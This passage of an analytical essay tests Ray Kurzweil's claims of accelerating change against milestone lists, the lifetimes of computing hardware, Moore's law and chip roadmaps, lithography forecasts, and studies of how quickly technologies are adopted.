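Lee did the same for 1906, using the printing press (450 years earlier), the steam engine (200), the railway (100), the telegraph (70), the telephone (30) and radio (12). The gap between each milestone and the next is on average half the earlier one's age in 1906, the same fraction as on Kurzweil's chart, and Lee joked that humans were due to transcend biology around 1945.

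The computer scientist Jaron Lanier recalled a similar series from the 1960s in *Postscript Re: Ray Kurzweil* (2000). To someone who plotted American independence, the Civil War, women's suffrage, the civil rights struggle and then a rush of newer movements, social progress would have seemed to be heading for a singularity in about 1969. Lanier also showed that choosing different milestones can lead to the opposite conclusion. Sputnik, the Apollo programme, the Space Shuttle and a run of failed Mars missions make a neat curve of decline.

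### One great invention a week

Kurzweil's chart stops about thirty years before he published it. In September 2005 the blogger Kevin Drum, writing for the *Washington Monthly*, extended the chart's diagonal line to the previous month and found that major inventions should by then be arriving about a week apart. If each gap is half the age of the event before it, an invention two weeks old should have a successor after one week.

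In *The Singularity Is Always Near*, a post on his blog The Technium, Kevin Kelly built on Drum's chart by pointing out that the line reaches zero at whatever date the chart is drawn. A chart drawn in 1800 would have put the singularity in 1800.

Kurzweil replied to Drum by email that nobody can validly extend a chart with two logarithmic scales. The chart's time axis counts years before the present, so it can't show future dates, and he said he had drawn it only to show that change had accelerated in the past. He said a forecast needs an ordinary time axis, and referred Drum to his chart of how quickly the public adopted the telephone, television and the mobile phone. Kurzweil is right that the line can't be extended into the future, but Drum had extended it only to the present. The reply is also a significant concession, because it means that a chart titled "Countdown to Singularity" can't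 be used to predict when the singularity will happen. That forecast has to rest on adoption times, which measure how quickly people take up a new technology rather than how much time passes between milestones.

Korotayev's curve is a better answer to Drum because its pole is in 2029 rather than at the present, so the expected gap in 2005 was about twelve years. The curve also contradicts Kelly's argument. In 1800 the expected gap was 111 years, so an unbiased chart drawn then would have followed the diagonal for most of its length and levelled off at gaps of about a century. Franklin's chart would have looked like Kurzweil's only if the pattern came from the way people choose events.

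### Fifteen lists

Kurzweil anticipated the objection that he had picked convenient events. Another chart in *The Singularity Is Near* combines fifteen lists of milestones, including those of Carl Sagan, the Encyclopaedia Britannica and the American Museum of Natural History, and its points cluster along the same diagonal.

The lists are less independent than they look. In *The Singularity Myth*, a hostile review of Kurzweil's book, Modis (2006) says that all the data came from two of his own articles. One of the fifteen lists was his own guesswork. Another, Paul Boyer's, arrived without dates, so Modis supplied them. In both cases he relied heavily on the twelve other lists he had collected. Kurzweil added the fifteenth, an average of thirteen of the others. One source was a biology professor's class assignment that had since disappeared from the Internet.

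Only Sagan's list covered the whole span from the Big Bang to the present with its own dates, and it shows most clearly where the acceleration comes from. His "Cosmic Calendar" compresses fifteen billion years into one year, so a day represents about 40 million years and a second represents 475. Between 570 and 250 million years ago, the entries come about one calendar day apart. From the first dynasties of Egypt and Sumer to the Renaissance, they come every 400 or 500 years, or roughly one per calendar second. The spacing is even within each stretch, and the gaps shrink because Sagan changes from days to seconds as he nears the present.

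Combining lists from different specialists produces much the same pattern. A symposium on the history of life listed 18 events over 4.6 billion years, an average of one every 270 million. Its entries between 600 and 100 million years ago are exactly 100 million years apart. A book on human fossils listed 14 species over the last 4.4 million years, an average of one every 330,000. Neither list was meant to show that anything had sped up. Each covered its period with a manageable number of entries, so the shorter, more recent period had shorter gaps. Such lists form a diagonal when plotted together.

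### Different authors, same viewpoint

Korotayev offers a stronger defence, that Modis and Panov produced nearly the same curve without sharing any sources. Modis relied on Western works in English, while 18 of Panov's 30 references were by Russian scientists writing in Russian.

Modis and Panov could still share a bias, even if they worked independently. Both looked back from the first years of the twenty-first century, so recent events may have seemed more important to them than distant ones. Schmidhuber made the same complaint about the historians Kurzweil cites, who are all contemporaries.

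They both also relied on older conventions for dividing up the past. Panov's revolutions include the beginnings of the Palaeozoic, Mesozoic and Cenozoic eras, the Neogene and Quaternary periods, successive Stone Age cultures, and finally antiquity, the Middle Ages and modern times. Geologists and archaeologists divide recent times more finely because more evidence survives from them. Russian and American textbooks both follow these divisions.

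Modis's method produces some of the even spacing itself. In his 2025 analysis, Modis sorted 56 major events into bins that widen geometrically into the past, then took one milestone from each occupied bin and gave it the average date of the bin's events. Wherever neighbouring bins are all occupied, the milestones must therefore be roughly evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale.

Modis himself has wondered whether there is any acceleration at all. In a 2012 book chapter, he wrote that the natural fading of memory would be enough to explain the exponential pattern. Someone had told him that Facebook belonged on the list of milestones because it was as important as the Internet. Modis asked whether Thomas Edison would have agreed, and whether anyone in a thousand years would know what Facebook or the Internet was.

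When Modis reprinted the passage in 2025, he added an answer. He argued that the most important milestones should survive in memory, and that his forecasts depend mostly on the six since the Renaissance, a period too short for anyone to have forgotten a great one. But five centuries seem long enough to forget one. His 2002 list has nothing between the industrial revolution, dated 1775, and the modern physics and electricity of 1900. It omits the railway and the telegraph, which take up two of the six places on Lee's list for 1906. Panov includes a revolution of the 1830s and names the telegraph.

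### What survives the objection

The argument from memory shows that the charts would look much the same whether or not history had accelerated, but not that history moved at a constant speed. Lee accepts that technology changes faster than living things evolve, and that it has changed faster recently than it did thousands of years ago. Under any reasonable choice of milestones, a seventy-year-old in 1900 had seen more technological change than a farmer of the same age in 1000 BC. The first had seen the telegraph, photography, the telephone and electric light arrive, while the second would have worked with tools much like those of his great-grandparents.

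Korotayev pointed out that world population followed the same kind of hyperbola until the early 1970s, and population estimates don't depend on anyone's choice of milestones. De Vries had proposed population as the explanation eleven days before the post on memory. *Two breakthroughs per century per billion people* (2006) compared Modis's milestones with population over the last two thousand years and found the constant ratio given in its title. If population is the explanation, the acceleration is real but should slow down when population growth does. De Vries suspected that population explained most of the pattern in historical times and left open how much was due to memory.

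The ratio of milestones to population is rough. Korotayev's two formulas imply about one milestone per century per billion people, half of de Vries's figure. Nearly six billion people were alive in 1995, so the milestone after the Internet should have come in about nine years by de Vries's ratio, or about eighteen by the lower one. Modis's next milestone, AI, came after 28 years. Population also can't explain the straight line over the billions of years before people existed, where the choice of events remains the simplest explanation.

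Kurzweil claims that the time between paradigm shifts halves every decade. Supporting this requires an estimate of how long the pace of change has taken to double in recent decades, not just evidence that change was faster in 1900 than in 1000 BC. But list-makers are least reliable at judging which developments matter when those developments are recent.

### Lists from another century

To avoid the shared viewpoint, one could take chronologies printed in about 1800 and 1900, select milestones by a fixed rule, and fit the same curve to each list. If history follows Korotayev's formula, the pole should stay near 2029 for every list, and a list from 1900 should have about one milestone from the nineteenth century. If the pattern comes from memory, the pole should move with the date of printing. A list from 1900 with the even spacing of the invented example would then have four milestones from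 the previous hundred years, at 5, 11, 26 and 59 years before 1900. A pole between the printing date and 2029 would suggest that both explanations are partly right.

The older chronologies would be awkward to use because many European ones from around 1800 began with the Creation in about 4000 BC, so they cover three powers of ten instead of nine. The shorter range matters less than it might seem, because the date of the pole depends almost entirely on the last few entries.

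Lee's list for 1906 has four milestones from the previous hundred years, counting the railway, as the memory explanation predicts. But Lee wrote it in 2006 to make a point, and Schmidhuber's historian of 1525 and Kelly's Franklin are imaginary too. The table compares four real cases with the two imaginary ones that include a calculated or suggested future date.

| Author | Date of writing | Date of convergence |
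|---|---|---|
| Schmidhuber's imaginary historian | 1525 | 1540 |
| Lee's imaginary list-maker | 1906 | 1945 |
| Henry Adams | 1909 | 1921 |
| Panov | 2005 | 2004 |
| Schmidhuber | 2006 | 2040 |
| Korotayev, using Modis's list | 2018 (list counts back from 2000) | 2029 |

All the dates of convergence fall within forty years of the writer's own time. But among the real cases, only Adams wrote in another era, and his case is weak evidence because he worked from the length of a single phase and his alternative calculation gave a date of about 2025. The cases are also affected by selection, since someone who expected history to converge in five hundred years would have had little reason to publish.

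In 1913, the French writer Charles Péguy thought that the world had changed more in the previous thirty years than in all the centuries since Christ. Kurzweil uses Péguy's sentence as an epigraph in *Chronology*, a timeline from one of his earlier books. Korotayev's formula implies about four milestones between the birth of Christ and 1883, and about a third of one between 1883 and 1913.

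## Has each kind of computing hardware lasted less long than the one before?

Computing hardware is a fairer test than a list of milestones because there are only a few kinds, historians broadly agree on what they are, and each does the same job as the one before. It is also the example that suits Kurzweil's argument best. *The future of accelerating intelligence* (Kurzweil, 2002) names five paradigms: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. A relay is a switch that an electromagnet opens and closes. A vacuum tube switches a stream of electrons with no moving parts, a transistor does so in a solid, and an integrated circuit puts many transistors on one chip. Each kind replaced the one before, so the dates of the shifts show how long each one lasted.

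### Five lifetimes

In *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (2007), the economist William Nordhaus collected prices and performance figures for 253 devices and listed the years that each kind of hardware spans in his sample. These spans overlap because old designs persisted after better ones appeared, so the last two columns of the table give a rougher estimate of when each kind led among new machines. The successive periods start with Herman Hollerith's punched-card tabulators for the 1890 US census, the first relay calculators around 1940, the electronic computer ENIAC in 1946, the first widely sold transistor computers in 1959, and the first commercial computers with integrated circuits around 1965.

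| Hardware | Years in Nordhaus's sample | Span | In the lead, roughly | Years in the lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electromechanical | 1902–1950 | 48 | 1890–1940 | 50 |
| Relays | 1939–1944 | 5 | 1940–1946 | 6 |
| Vacuum tubes | 1942–1961 | 19 | 1946–1959 | 13 |
| Discrete transistors | 1956–1979 | 23 | 1959–1965 | 6 |
| Integrated circuits | 1971–present (microprocessors) | 55 so far | 1965–present | 61 so far |

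The first four lifetimes get shorter overall, though not every one is shorter than the one before, and the fifth is the longest of all. The fifth would be even longer if counted from the invention of the integrated circuit in 1958 or its first sale in 1961. In Nordhaus's sample, each span after the relay's is longer than the one before.

It is doubtful whether relays should count as a separate kind of hardware. Engineers built only a few relay computers, electromechanical calculators outlasted them in the sample, and a relay is itself an electromechanical switch. If we merge the two, the lifetimes become 56, 13, 6 and 61 years. The first three then fit Kurzweil's claim, and someone writing in 1965 might well have expected integrated circuits to last two or three years. We could equally merge discrete transistors with integrated circuits, which are made of transistors, and get 56, 13 and 67.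 How finely we divide the history changes the early lifetimes a good deal, but the most recent lifetime is the longest in every version.

The fifth paradigm, integrated circuits, has not ended, but it has already lasted long enough for this test. Integrated circuits took over in 1965, and the ten-year halving of lifetimes may not have begun by then. But even if lifetimes had stayed at the vacuum tube's 13 years, integrated circuits would have been replaced by about 1978.

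Kurzweil's own forecast also implied that the integrated circuit would be the longest-lived paradigm on his list. His 2001 essay put paradigm shifts at only a few years, but it predicted that the integrated circuit's period of progress would end in 2019, after sixty years.

### Moore's law and the year 2019

The forecast was about Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. Gordon Moore, a co-founder of Intel, put the doubling time at one year in 1965 and at two years in 1975. The second figure held up well. According to *Accounting for Growth in the Information Age*, the first microprocessor had 2,300 transistors in 1971 and the Pentium 4 had 42 million in 2000, which works out at a doubling every two years and a few weeks.

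Kurzweil expected the doubling to stop no later than 2019, when transistor features would be a few atoms wide and chipmakers could gain nothing more by refining photolithography, the printing of circuits with light. His forecast about the doubling was good. TSMC (2025), the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, scheduled volume production of its N2 process for late 2025 and of the next full generation, A14, for 2028. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC unveils process technology roadmap through 2029* (2026) gives A14 a density 1.2 times that of N2 for a typical mix of circuits. Doubling every two years would multiply density by 2.8 over those three years. At the planned pace, density would take about eleven years to double.

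The second part was wrong, because photolithography is still in use, although the rate of improvement has fallen a long way. TSMC (2026) announced a process for 2029, A13, that is only a slightly smaller version of A14 and saves 6% in area. (Names such as "2-nanometre" are labels for generations and no longer correspond to the size of any part of the transistor.)

The intervals between generations are not shrinking either. The two full generations in TSMC's plans, N2 and A14, are three years apart, a year longer than Moore's doubling time. TSMC now plans a new process for phones every year and one for AI and other heavy computing every two years, but most of these are variants, so counting them all would make the pace seem to be quickening. TSMC expects its 2-nanometre family to be a "large and long-lasting node".

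Moore's law can still hold if transistors are counted per package instead of per chip, but most of the growth then comes from using more silicon, which has to be paid for, whereas Moore's doubling came largely from fitting more transistors into the same area. TSMC, for example, mounts several chips side by side on a shared base and measures the package in reticles. A reticle is the largest area that a lithography machine can print in one exposure. TSMC was producing packages of 5.5 reticles in 2026 and plans one of 14 reticles for 2028, which would hold two and a half times as much silicon, with room for about ten large processor chips and twenty stacks of memory.

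### A sixth paradigm, or a taller fifth?

Kurzweil predicted that three-dimensional computing would take over from flat chips. His candidates included carbon nanotubes, optical computing, DNA computing, quantum computing and three-dimensional silicon chips. The industry is recognisably building the last of these. The memory beside AI processors is made of stacked chips. TSMC also stacks processor chips, and expects to offer A14 chips stacked on A14 chips in 2029. The Belgian research institute imec plans to go further, with a roadmap that shifts the emphasis from shrinking transistors to shrinking the standard blocks of circuitry that contain them, building vertically, and improving power supply and cooling (TechNews, *imec 公布製程藍圖*, 2026). Transistors stacked one above the other should become viable at the 0.7-nanometre generation, according to Shilov's *Imec's 2026 roadmap details 0.3nm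 nodes by 2038* (2026).

Kurzweil gives the shrinking of transistors as an example of a paradigm. If most gains in computing now come from other sources, a new paradigm is replacing that one, close to the date he predicted.

The case against is that almost all of the older technology is still in use. The chips in a stack are integrated circuits, made of silicon transistors that manufacturers print on wafers with light, as they did in the 1960s. The transistor's shape has changed, however. Its channel, which carries the current, used to lie flat under the gate that controls it. In the next design, the FinFET, the channel was an upright fin with the gate on three sides, and in N2 it is a set of thin sheets surrounded by the gate. Silicon Semiconductor's *Unleashing the intelligence revolution* treats these "gate-all-around" transistors as the latest step in a continuing evolution. The principles,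 materials and techniques are largely the same, so it is hard to call this a shift by Dosi's definition.

A change of material would be a better candidate. James (2026), in *Post-silicon era gets closer*, reports that imec, TSMC and the equipment maker ASML built transistors from "2D" materials, which are only atoms thick, and that 94% of the devices worked. This is still research, but they used standard production tools and a full-sized wafer, so a successor of this kind would reuse much of the equipment in present factories.

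The second view seems closer to the truth, since a stack of integrated circuits depends on the old approach at every level. But the choice matters little for the halving claim. Even if Kurzweil's sixth paradigm did take over in 2019, the fifth would have led for 54 years, or lasted 61 years from its invention. That is about as long as the electromechanical period and several times as long as the period of vacuum tubes or discrete transistors.

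### Three years, two years, one year

The rate of improvement in computing did accelerate for most of a century. Kurzweil plotted the computing speed that $1,000 could buy on each of 49 machines. The doubling time fell from three years between 1910 and 1950 to two years in the 1950s and one year by 2001. Moravec (1998), in *ROBOT*, found much the same with 150 machines: a thousandfold gain from 1900 to 1940, a millionfold gain from 1940 to 1980, and faster progress after that.

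Nordhaus found a less regular history. His unit of computing power is that of a person calculating by hand, who can add two five-digit numbers in about seven seconds and multiply them in about eighty. He linked measures suited to each period, from addition times for early calculators to benchmark programs for modern computers. By 2006 a unit of computing power cost about seven trillion times less than it had by hand. Nearly all of that fall came after a break in the trend around 1944. The halving times below follow from Nordhaus's estimated annual rates.

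| Period | Years for the cost of computing to halve | Hardware that took the lead |
|---|---|---|
| Before 1945 | more than 100 | electromechanical, relays |
| 1945–1955 | 1.5 | vacuum tubes |
| 1955–1965 | 1.6 | discrete transistors |
| 1965–1975 | 1.9 | integrated circuits |
| 1975–1985 | 3.2 | none |
| 1985–1995 | 0.9 | none |
| 1995–2006 | 1.1 | none |

The first row is the least certain. Nordhaus warned of large errors in the figures before 1945, and other calculations in the same paper show modest progress in that period. Still, one of his examples suggests how modest that progress was. In Tokyo in 1946, the US Army's most expert electric calculator operator in Japan competed against an abacus champion from the Japanese postal ministry. The abacus champion won four of the five contests, taking an average of 75 seconds to add fifty numbers, against 120 for the calculator operator.

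After the war, improvement slowed a little when transistors arrived and again when integrated circuits did. Nordhaus could not explain the slowdown of the 1960s and 1970s. Then, between the decade before 1985 and the decade after, the halving time fell from more than three years to less than one, although computers used integrated circuits throughout. Some of this speedup came from better computer design, because performance grew faster than the number of transistors, exceeding the pace of Moore's law by 18 percentage points a year from 1982 to 2001.

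The two longest-lived paradigms improved at very different rates. Electromechanical machines improved slowly during their half century as the leading technology, while integrated circuits have lasted even longer and improved very quickly. A paradigm with a short doubling time can evidently still last for decades.

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2011), in *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology*, tested the acceleration more formally. They used six series on the storage, transmission and processing of information, five of which go back to the nineteenth century, and kept only the record-setting performance at each date. Every series runs through several kinds of hardware. They then fitted a curve for performance *y* at time *t*,

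y(t) = (1 + λ(α + βt))^(1/λ),

where α and β set the level and the initial speed of growth. The number λ sets the shape. As λ approaches zero the curve becomes an ordinary exponential with a constant doubling time. If λ is negative, the doubling time falls by the same amount every year until it reaches zero, so the curve is a hyperbola of the kind that Korotayev fitted to milestones.

In all six series λ was clearly negative, and Nagy and colleagues rejected steady exponential growth. Kurzweil's double exponential, in which the doubling time falls by a constant percentage and never reaches zero, scored worse than the hyperbola in four of the six series. Two exponentials joined at a break scored better than the hyperbola in five. These differences were too small for the researchers to say which model should replace steady exponential growth. They also declined to treat the breaks as technological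 revolutions, as Nordhaus had treated the break in the 1940s, and considered the dates at which the hyperbolas became infinite too uncertain to be meaningful.

Since then the acceleration has stopped, at least in the price of hardware. Blok's *Trends in Computing* (2011) tracked the prices of computer components, and he updated his data until 2021, by which time he saw a "dramatic slowdown". For AI chips, the research group Epoch AI found that performance per dollar grew by about 49% a year from 2023 to 2025, doubling every 1.7 years. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) still gave that figure in November 2026. Growth was nearly flat until the middle of 2024, then very fast as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. The doubling time was also 1.7 years between Nvidia's P100 of 2016 and its GB300 of 2025, which offers about 37 times as much performance per dollar.

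These figures come from the specifications of specialised chips, so they are only loosely comparable with Nordhaus's benchmarks. But a doubling time of 1.7 years is closer to Kurzweil's figure for the 1950s and early 1960s than to his figure for 2001, and his theory implies that it should now be well under a year. He expected growing expenditure to help make each doubling arrive sooner. On Epoch AI's figures, quarterly spending on AI chips rose about sixteenfold between early 2023 and late 2025, to some $60 billion. Three years may be too short for that spending to improve chip designs, and Nvidia's high profit margins reduce the performance that a dollar buys.

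### Why forecasters buried optical lithography too early

If paradigms end through exhaustion, as Kurzweil holds, it should be possible to predict their end from the physics. *Of Life Cycles Real and Imaginary* (Henderson, 1994) examines the industry's attempt to do this for the machines that print circuits on silicon with visible or ultraviolet light. Experts had been predicting since 1977 that X-rays or electron beams would replace these machines. IBM alone had spent over a billion dollars on X-ray lithography, but light still dominated production when Henderson wrote.

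The forecasters had a respectable formula, the Rayleigh criterion:

smallest feature = k × wavelength / numerical aperture.

The numerical aperture measures the size of the lens, and *k* covers such things as lens quality and the chemistry of the light-sensitive coating. In the late 1970s engineers took *k* to be 1 and the largest usable aperture to be 0.167, and they thought wavelengths below 0.24 micrometres were impractical. On those assumptions, the smallest possible feature was 0.24 / 0.167, or about 1.44 micrometres, and X-rays, which have far shorter wavelengths, would be needed before the end of the 1980s.

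Much of the 0.167 figure came from what chipmakers were used to, although it looked like a fact about lenses. A larger lens prints finer lines but has a shallower depth of focus, the distance the wafer can be out of position before the image blurs. That depth was 0.5 × wavelength / aperture². Chipmakers wanted it to be three times the size of the smallest feature, or 3 × wavelength / aperture. Setting the two expressions equal gives an aperture of 0.5 / 3, or 0.167.

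During the 1980s chipmakers learned to control their processes well enough to accept a ratio of one to one, which allows an aperture of 0.5. Nikon and Canon developed the larger lenses, after the industry had moved away from machines with curved mirrors that could not easily go beyond an aperture of 0.167. Better coatings and tighter production control brought *k* down to 0.8 in factories and 0.5 in laboratories. With the aperture and *k* both at 0.5, the same wavelength prints features of 0.24 micrometres, a sixth of the supposed limit. The formula was correct, but the forecasters had treated the lenses, coatings and customers' habits of the time as if they were part of the physics.

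Meanwhile, the challengers had to print ever smaller features. Engineers designed the first X-ray machines to print features of 1 to 1.5 micrometres, but by 1994 such a machine had to print features close to 0.1 micrometres to be worth buying. Better laboratory results were not enough either. According to Pease, researchers had drawn lines less than 0.1 micrometres wide with an electron beam as early as 1960. He concluded that a new technology must be ten times better than an established one to displace it.

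Henderson pointed out that if X-ray lithography had replaced optical lithography on schedule, people could have said that the older technology had reached its natural limit, and the S-curve would have seemed to predict it. This is a problem for any theory in which paradigms end when they reach their limits, because people usually identify the limit after the replacement has happened.

In 1994, experts predicted a new limit of 0.20 micrometres, which they expected the industry to reach within three or four years, but they were too early again. Resor says a later roadmap, which gave optical lithography two more generations and six more years, "didn't last long". SemiWiki records that chipmakers were still using optical methods at the 14-nanometre generation. A successor entered mass production in about 2019, more than forty years after the first forecasts, when manufacturers began to print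 the finest layers with extreme ultraviolet light at a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. They still use the older machines for many other layers. The next step is a version of the new machines with a larger numerical aperture, known as High-NA. Intel plans to use it from 2027 or 2028, but TSMC has found ways to do without it in every process it has announced through 2029.

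## Are new technologies adopted faster than old ones were?

Chipmakers took some forty years to adopt a successor to optical lithography, but Kurzweil's evidence about adoption comes from the American public, who were more eager buyers. His chart "Mass Use of Inventions" plots how many years each new communications technology took to reach a quarter of the US population. When Kurzweil showed it in a 2006 talk, he described the paradigm shift rate as the rate at which people introduce new ways of doing things and adopt new technologies, but the chart covers only adoption. The Economist redrew it in March 2014 for the Web's 25th birthday, and DeSilver (2014), in *Chart of the Week*, shared it with Pew Research Center readers as an illustration of "ever-accelerating" adoption.

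Kurzweil's adoption times differ between sources. He gave 35 years for the telephone in the notes to his book and half a century in the talk. For the mobile phone, Kurzweil (2007) gave seven years, while the rates in the book imply about thirteen. The actual interval was fifteen years if counted from the first commercial US network in 1983 to 1998, when there were 69 million subscriptions for 276 million people.

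These differences affect Kurzweil's nine-year halving time, which is calculated from adoption times of thirteen years for the mobile phone and seven for the Web. If the mobile phone took fifteen years, the halving time is about seven years. If it took seven, adoption did not speed up between the mobile phone and the Web.

### When to start the clock

Oliver Lodge demonstrated a wireless telegraph in 1894, but the first public radio station in the United States began broadcasting only in November 1920. In between, ships and armies used radio to send messages, but households had nothing to listen to. Measuring radio's adoption time from 1894 instead of 1920 makes it 26 years longer.

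According to a popular claim, radio took 38 years to reach 50 million people, television 13 and the Internet only four. Hannemyr (2003), in *The Internet as Hyperbole*, collected several hundred versions of it, credited to more than a dozen people, including Bill Gates. The earliest source was a graph in a 1997 report by the investment bank Morgan Stanley, which the US Department of Commerce put into words the following year. The graph implies that only 28% of Americans used radio in 1960, which no other statistics support. The department measured the Internet's growth from 1993, when the Mosaic web browser was released. It also counted Internet users worldwide, although the radio and television figures were for the United States.

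Hannemyr recalculated the figures for the United States alone, mostly from census data on households, and counted from when each technology took the form that lasted. For the telephone, that was the first switchboard on which subscribers could call one another, and for the Internet it was the arrival of commercial providers. The last column of the table uses the same user counts but starts from an earlier date.

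| Technology | Hannemyr's start | Years to 50 million US users | Years from an earlier start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telephone | 1878 | 43 | 45 (Bell's working device, 1876) |
| Radio | 1920 | about 9 | about 35 (Lodge's demonstration, 1894) |
| Television | 1945 | about 8 | about 42 (first patent, 1911) |
| Internet | 1989 | about 9 | about 29 (ARPANET, 1969) |

With Hannemyr's dates, the telephone was adopted slowly and radio, television and the Internet about equally fast, so adoption did not accelerate after 1920. The earlier dates show some acceleration, but at that rate adoption time would take well over a century to halve. The series of 38, 13 and 4 years for radio, television and the Internet appears only if radio is counted from an early date and the Internet from a late one.

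Fifty million people also became a smaller share of the US population, falling from about two fifths in 1929 to less than a fifth in 1998. Ten years after their starting dates, radio had reached about 46% of Americans, television 48% and the Internet 28%. The comparison may still overstate the Internet's reach, because Hannemyr counted everyone in a connected household as a user, and people were probably less likely to use their household's Internet connection than to listen to its radio.

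Hannemyr later found that an article in *Communications of the ACM* had cited the paper as proof that the Internet spread faster than earlier media. The article had quoted the sentence that the paper set out to refute.

### Where to stop it

Measuring the time between two levels of ownership avoids arguments about the starting date. The blog post *The Spread of Technology since 1900* (2012) counted the years each technology took to go from 10% to 50% of American households. The video recorder was fastest, at two years. Radio took five, the mobile phone six, the Internet seven, the telephone 32 and the washing machine 34. By this measure, radio spread slightly faster in the 1920s than mobile phones did in the 1990s.

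The same technology can seem to spread quickly or slowly depending on the adoption threshold. Caslon Analytics' *Communication Statistics* lists AM radio as taking 38 years to reach 50 million Americans but only 15 to reach 70% of households. In the 1930s, 70% of households meant nearly 90 million people, so radio seems to have reached the larger audience first. The two figures must therefore have different starting dates. By the household measure, the mobile phone took 20 years, five years longer than radio.

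Sood and Van den Bulte (2020) studied 15 consumer durables in 86 countries. They looked separately at how long products took to reach 10% of households and how long they took to reach 50%, because in poorer countries the first tenth of households to buy a product may be the richest tenth.

### Thirty-one appliances

The best evidence that American households really have sped up comes from Van den Bulte (2000), in *New Product Diffusion Acceleration*. The study covers 31 electrical household durables between 1923 and 1996 and fits an S-curve to each:

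share of households at time *t* = M / (1 + e^(−b(*t* − *t*₀))).

*M* is the ceiling, the share of households that will ever own the product, and *t*₀ is the date when ownership reaches half of *M*. The slope *b* sets the speed. Going from 10% to 90% of the ceiling takes 2 ln 9 / *b*, or about 4.4 / *b*, years. Van den Bulte estimated the ceilings and slopes of all the products together, so a product that appealed to only a third of households could still count as fast.

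A product that reached 5% of households in 1946 took an estimated 13.8 years to go from 10% to 90% of its maximum adoption, while one that reached 5% in 1980 took half as long, 6.9 years. If adoption time had halved every decade instead of over 34 years, the second product would have needed only about sixteen months. The slope of the adoption curve rose by a roughly constant amount, 0.09 per decade, rather than by a constant percentage. If that continued, the next halving would take about seventy years.

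Van den Bulte then examined why adoption had sped up. He found that rising purchasing power, the business cycle, demographic change and the kinds of product on sale explained almost all the differences in speed, and that no trend remained after allowing for them. Expensive products, for example, spread at different speeds from cheap ones. Products with competing technical standards, such as personal computers and video recorders, spread unusually fast but appeared only late in the period. Radio, television and mobile phones, which needed large investments in infrastructure, also spread faster than other products once they had passed 5% adoption. Some of the wait for infrastructure probably came before that point, so this measure excludes it.

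Adoption has accelerated, but this reflects buyers' incomes as much as the technology. A household with more money can buy a new appliance sooner, even if inventors work no faster than before. The acceleration so far is not evidence that adoption would keep speeding up if incomes stopped rising.

### How long a technology takes to arrive

Households in one rich country are a narrow sample. *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) covers 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries, from steamships and railways to MRI scanners and the Internet. Comin and Hobijn estimated each country's adoption lag, the time between a technology's invention and its arrival there. Because records rarely give the date of arrival, they inferred it from the curve of the technology's use, which rises steeply just after arrival and flattens later. For steam and motor ships, invented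 in 1788, an earlier version of the study puts the arrival at 1813 in the United States, 1868 in Argentina, 1901 in Japan and 1959 in Nigeria.

The average lag between a technology's invention and its arrival was 45 years. In an earlier version of the paper, Comin and Hobijn (2008) found that the lag was 4.3 years shorter, on average, for technologies invented a decade later. The trend was almost the same before and after 1950, so it began long before computers. They noted that the trend cannot continue forever. The Internet, which they date to 1983, already has an average lag of six or seven years, so at 4.3 years per decade the lag would reach zero for technologies invented around 2000.

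Some of the decline in adoption lags may come from right-censoring. These data end in 2003, so the longest lag they could record was twenty years for the Internet but more than two centuries for the steamship.

*If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* (Comin and Mestieri, 2017) estimates how long 25 technologies took to reach 139 countries after they were invented. The average lag was 42 years, ranging from 130 for mechanical spindles to six for the Internet. For each year later that a technology was invented, the lag was about 0.8% shorter in Western countries and about 1.1% shorter elsewhere, so poorer countries were catching up in how soon they adopted new technologies.

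Non-Western countries were catching up with the West in how soon they got new technologies, but not in how much they used them. Comin and Mestieri also estimated how heavily each country uses a technology once it has it, after allowing for income, and found that the gap between Western and other countries is wider for newer technologies than for older ones. Averaged over all the countries in the sample, use of spindles is about 83% of the Western level, while use of the Internet is 47% and use of cars is 27%.

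In *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, Fink, Menéndez and Raffo extended the same method to 31 technologies, adding renewable energy, electric cars and three generations of mobile network. Solar power has an average lag of 56 years, longer than the telephone's 51. Electric cars have a lag of 37 years, even though the study dates them from a 1973 General Motors prototype and excludes those on the road before the First World War. Fourth-generation (4G) mobile networks have a lag of two years.

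The following halving times compare these results with Kurzweil's. All but the first two come from converting the studies' annual rates of decline.

| Study | What it timed | Years for the time to halve |
|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | Launch to a quarter of Americans, mobile phone to Web | 9 |
| Van den Bulte | 10% to 90% of the ceiling, US appliances | 34 |
| Comin and Mestieri | Invention to arrival, Western countries | 91 |
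| Comin and Mestieri | Invention to arrival, other countries | 65 |
| Fink and colleagues | Invention to arrival, technologies from before 1990 | 75 |
| Fink and colleagues | Invention to arrival, technologies from after 1990 | 12 |

The last row's apparent support for Kurzweil depends entirely on 2G, 3G and 4G. These are successive versions of one technology, and a new version can use many of the previous one's masts and licences and keep many of its customers. The study also measures them by coverage, so a person within range of a 4G signal counts even without a phone. Both caveats apply to the study's finding that developing countries now use the newest technologies about as intensively as rich countries do.

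### What ChatGPT did not have to build

Generative AI has spread quickly. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. The company reported 100 million weekly users in 2023 and more than 800 million in October 2025, just under three years after the release.

How quickly ChatGPT was adopted also depends on the threshold and the starting date, both of which are debatable. Eight hundred million weekly users is about a tenth of the world's population, and someone who asks ChatGPT one question a week counts the same as someone who uses it all day. The three years run from ChatGPT's release, but researchers were training neural networks, the kind of program behind it, in the 1950s.

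Much of the speed comes from older technologies already being in place. In an earlier study of how technologies spread between countries, Comin and Hobijn found that having adopted a technology's predecessors was one of the most important influences on how fast a country adopted it. New telephone subscribers had to wait for a company to run a wire to the house, whereas new ChatGPT users already had a phone or computer, a network connection and a web browser, and could start within a minute at no cost. In 1985, only one American household in ten had a computer, so ChatGPT could not have reached a quarter of the population however good it was.

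The Internet also inherited existing users, though on a smaller scale. Hannemyr notes that CompuServe, America Online and Prodigy had run their own online services for years before connecting to the Internet in 1994 and 1995, adding about eight million subscribers.

### Radios and video recorders

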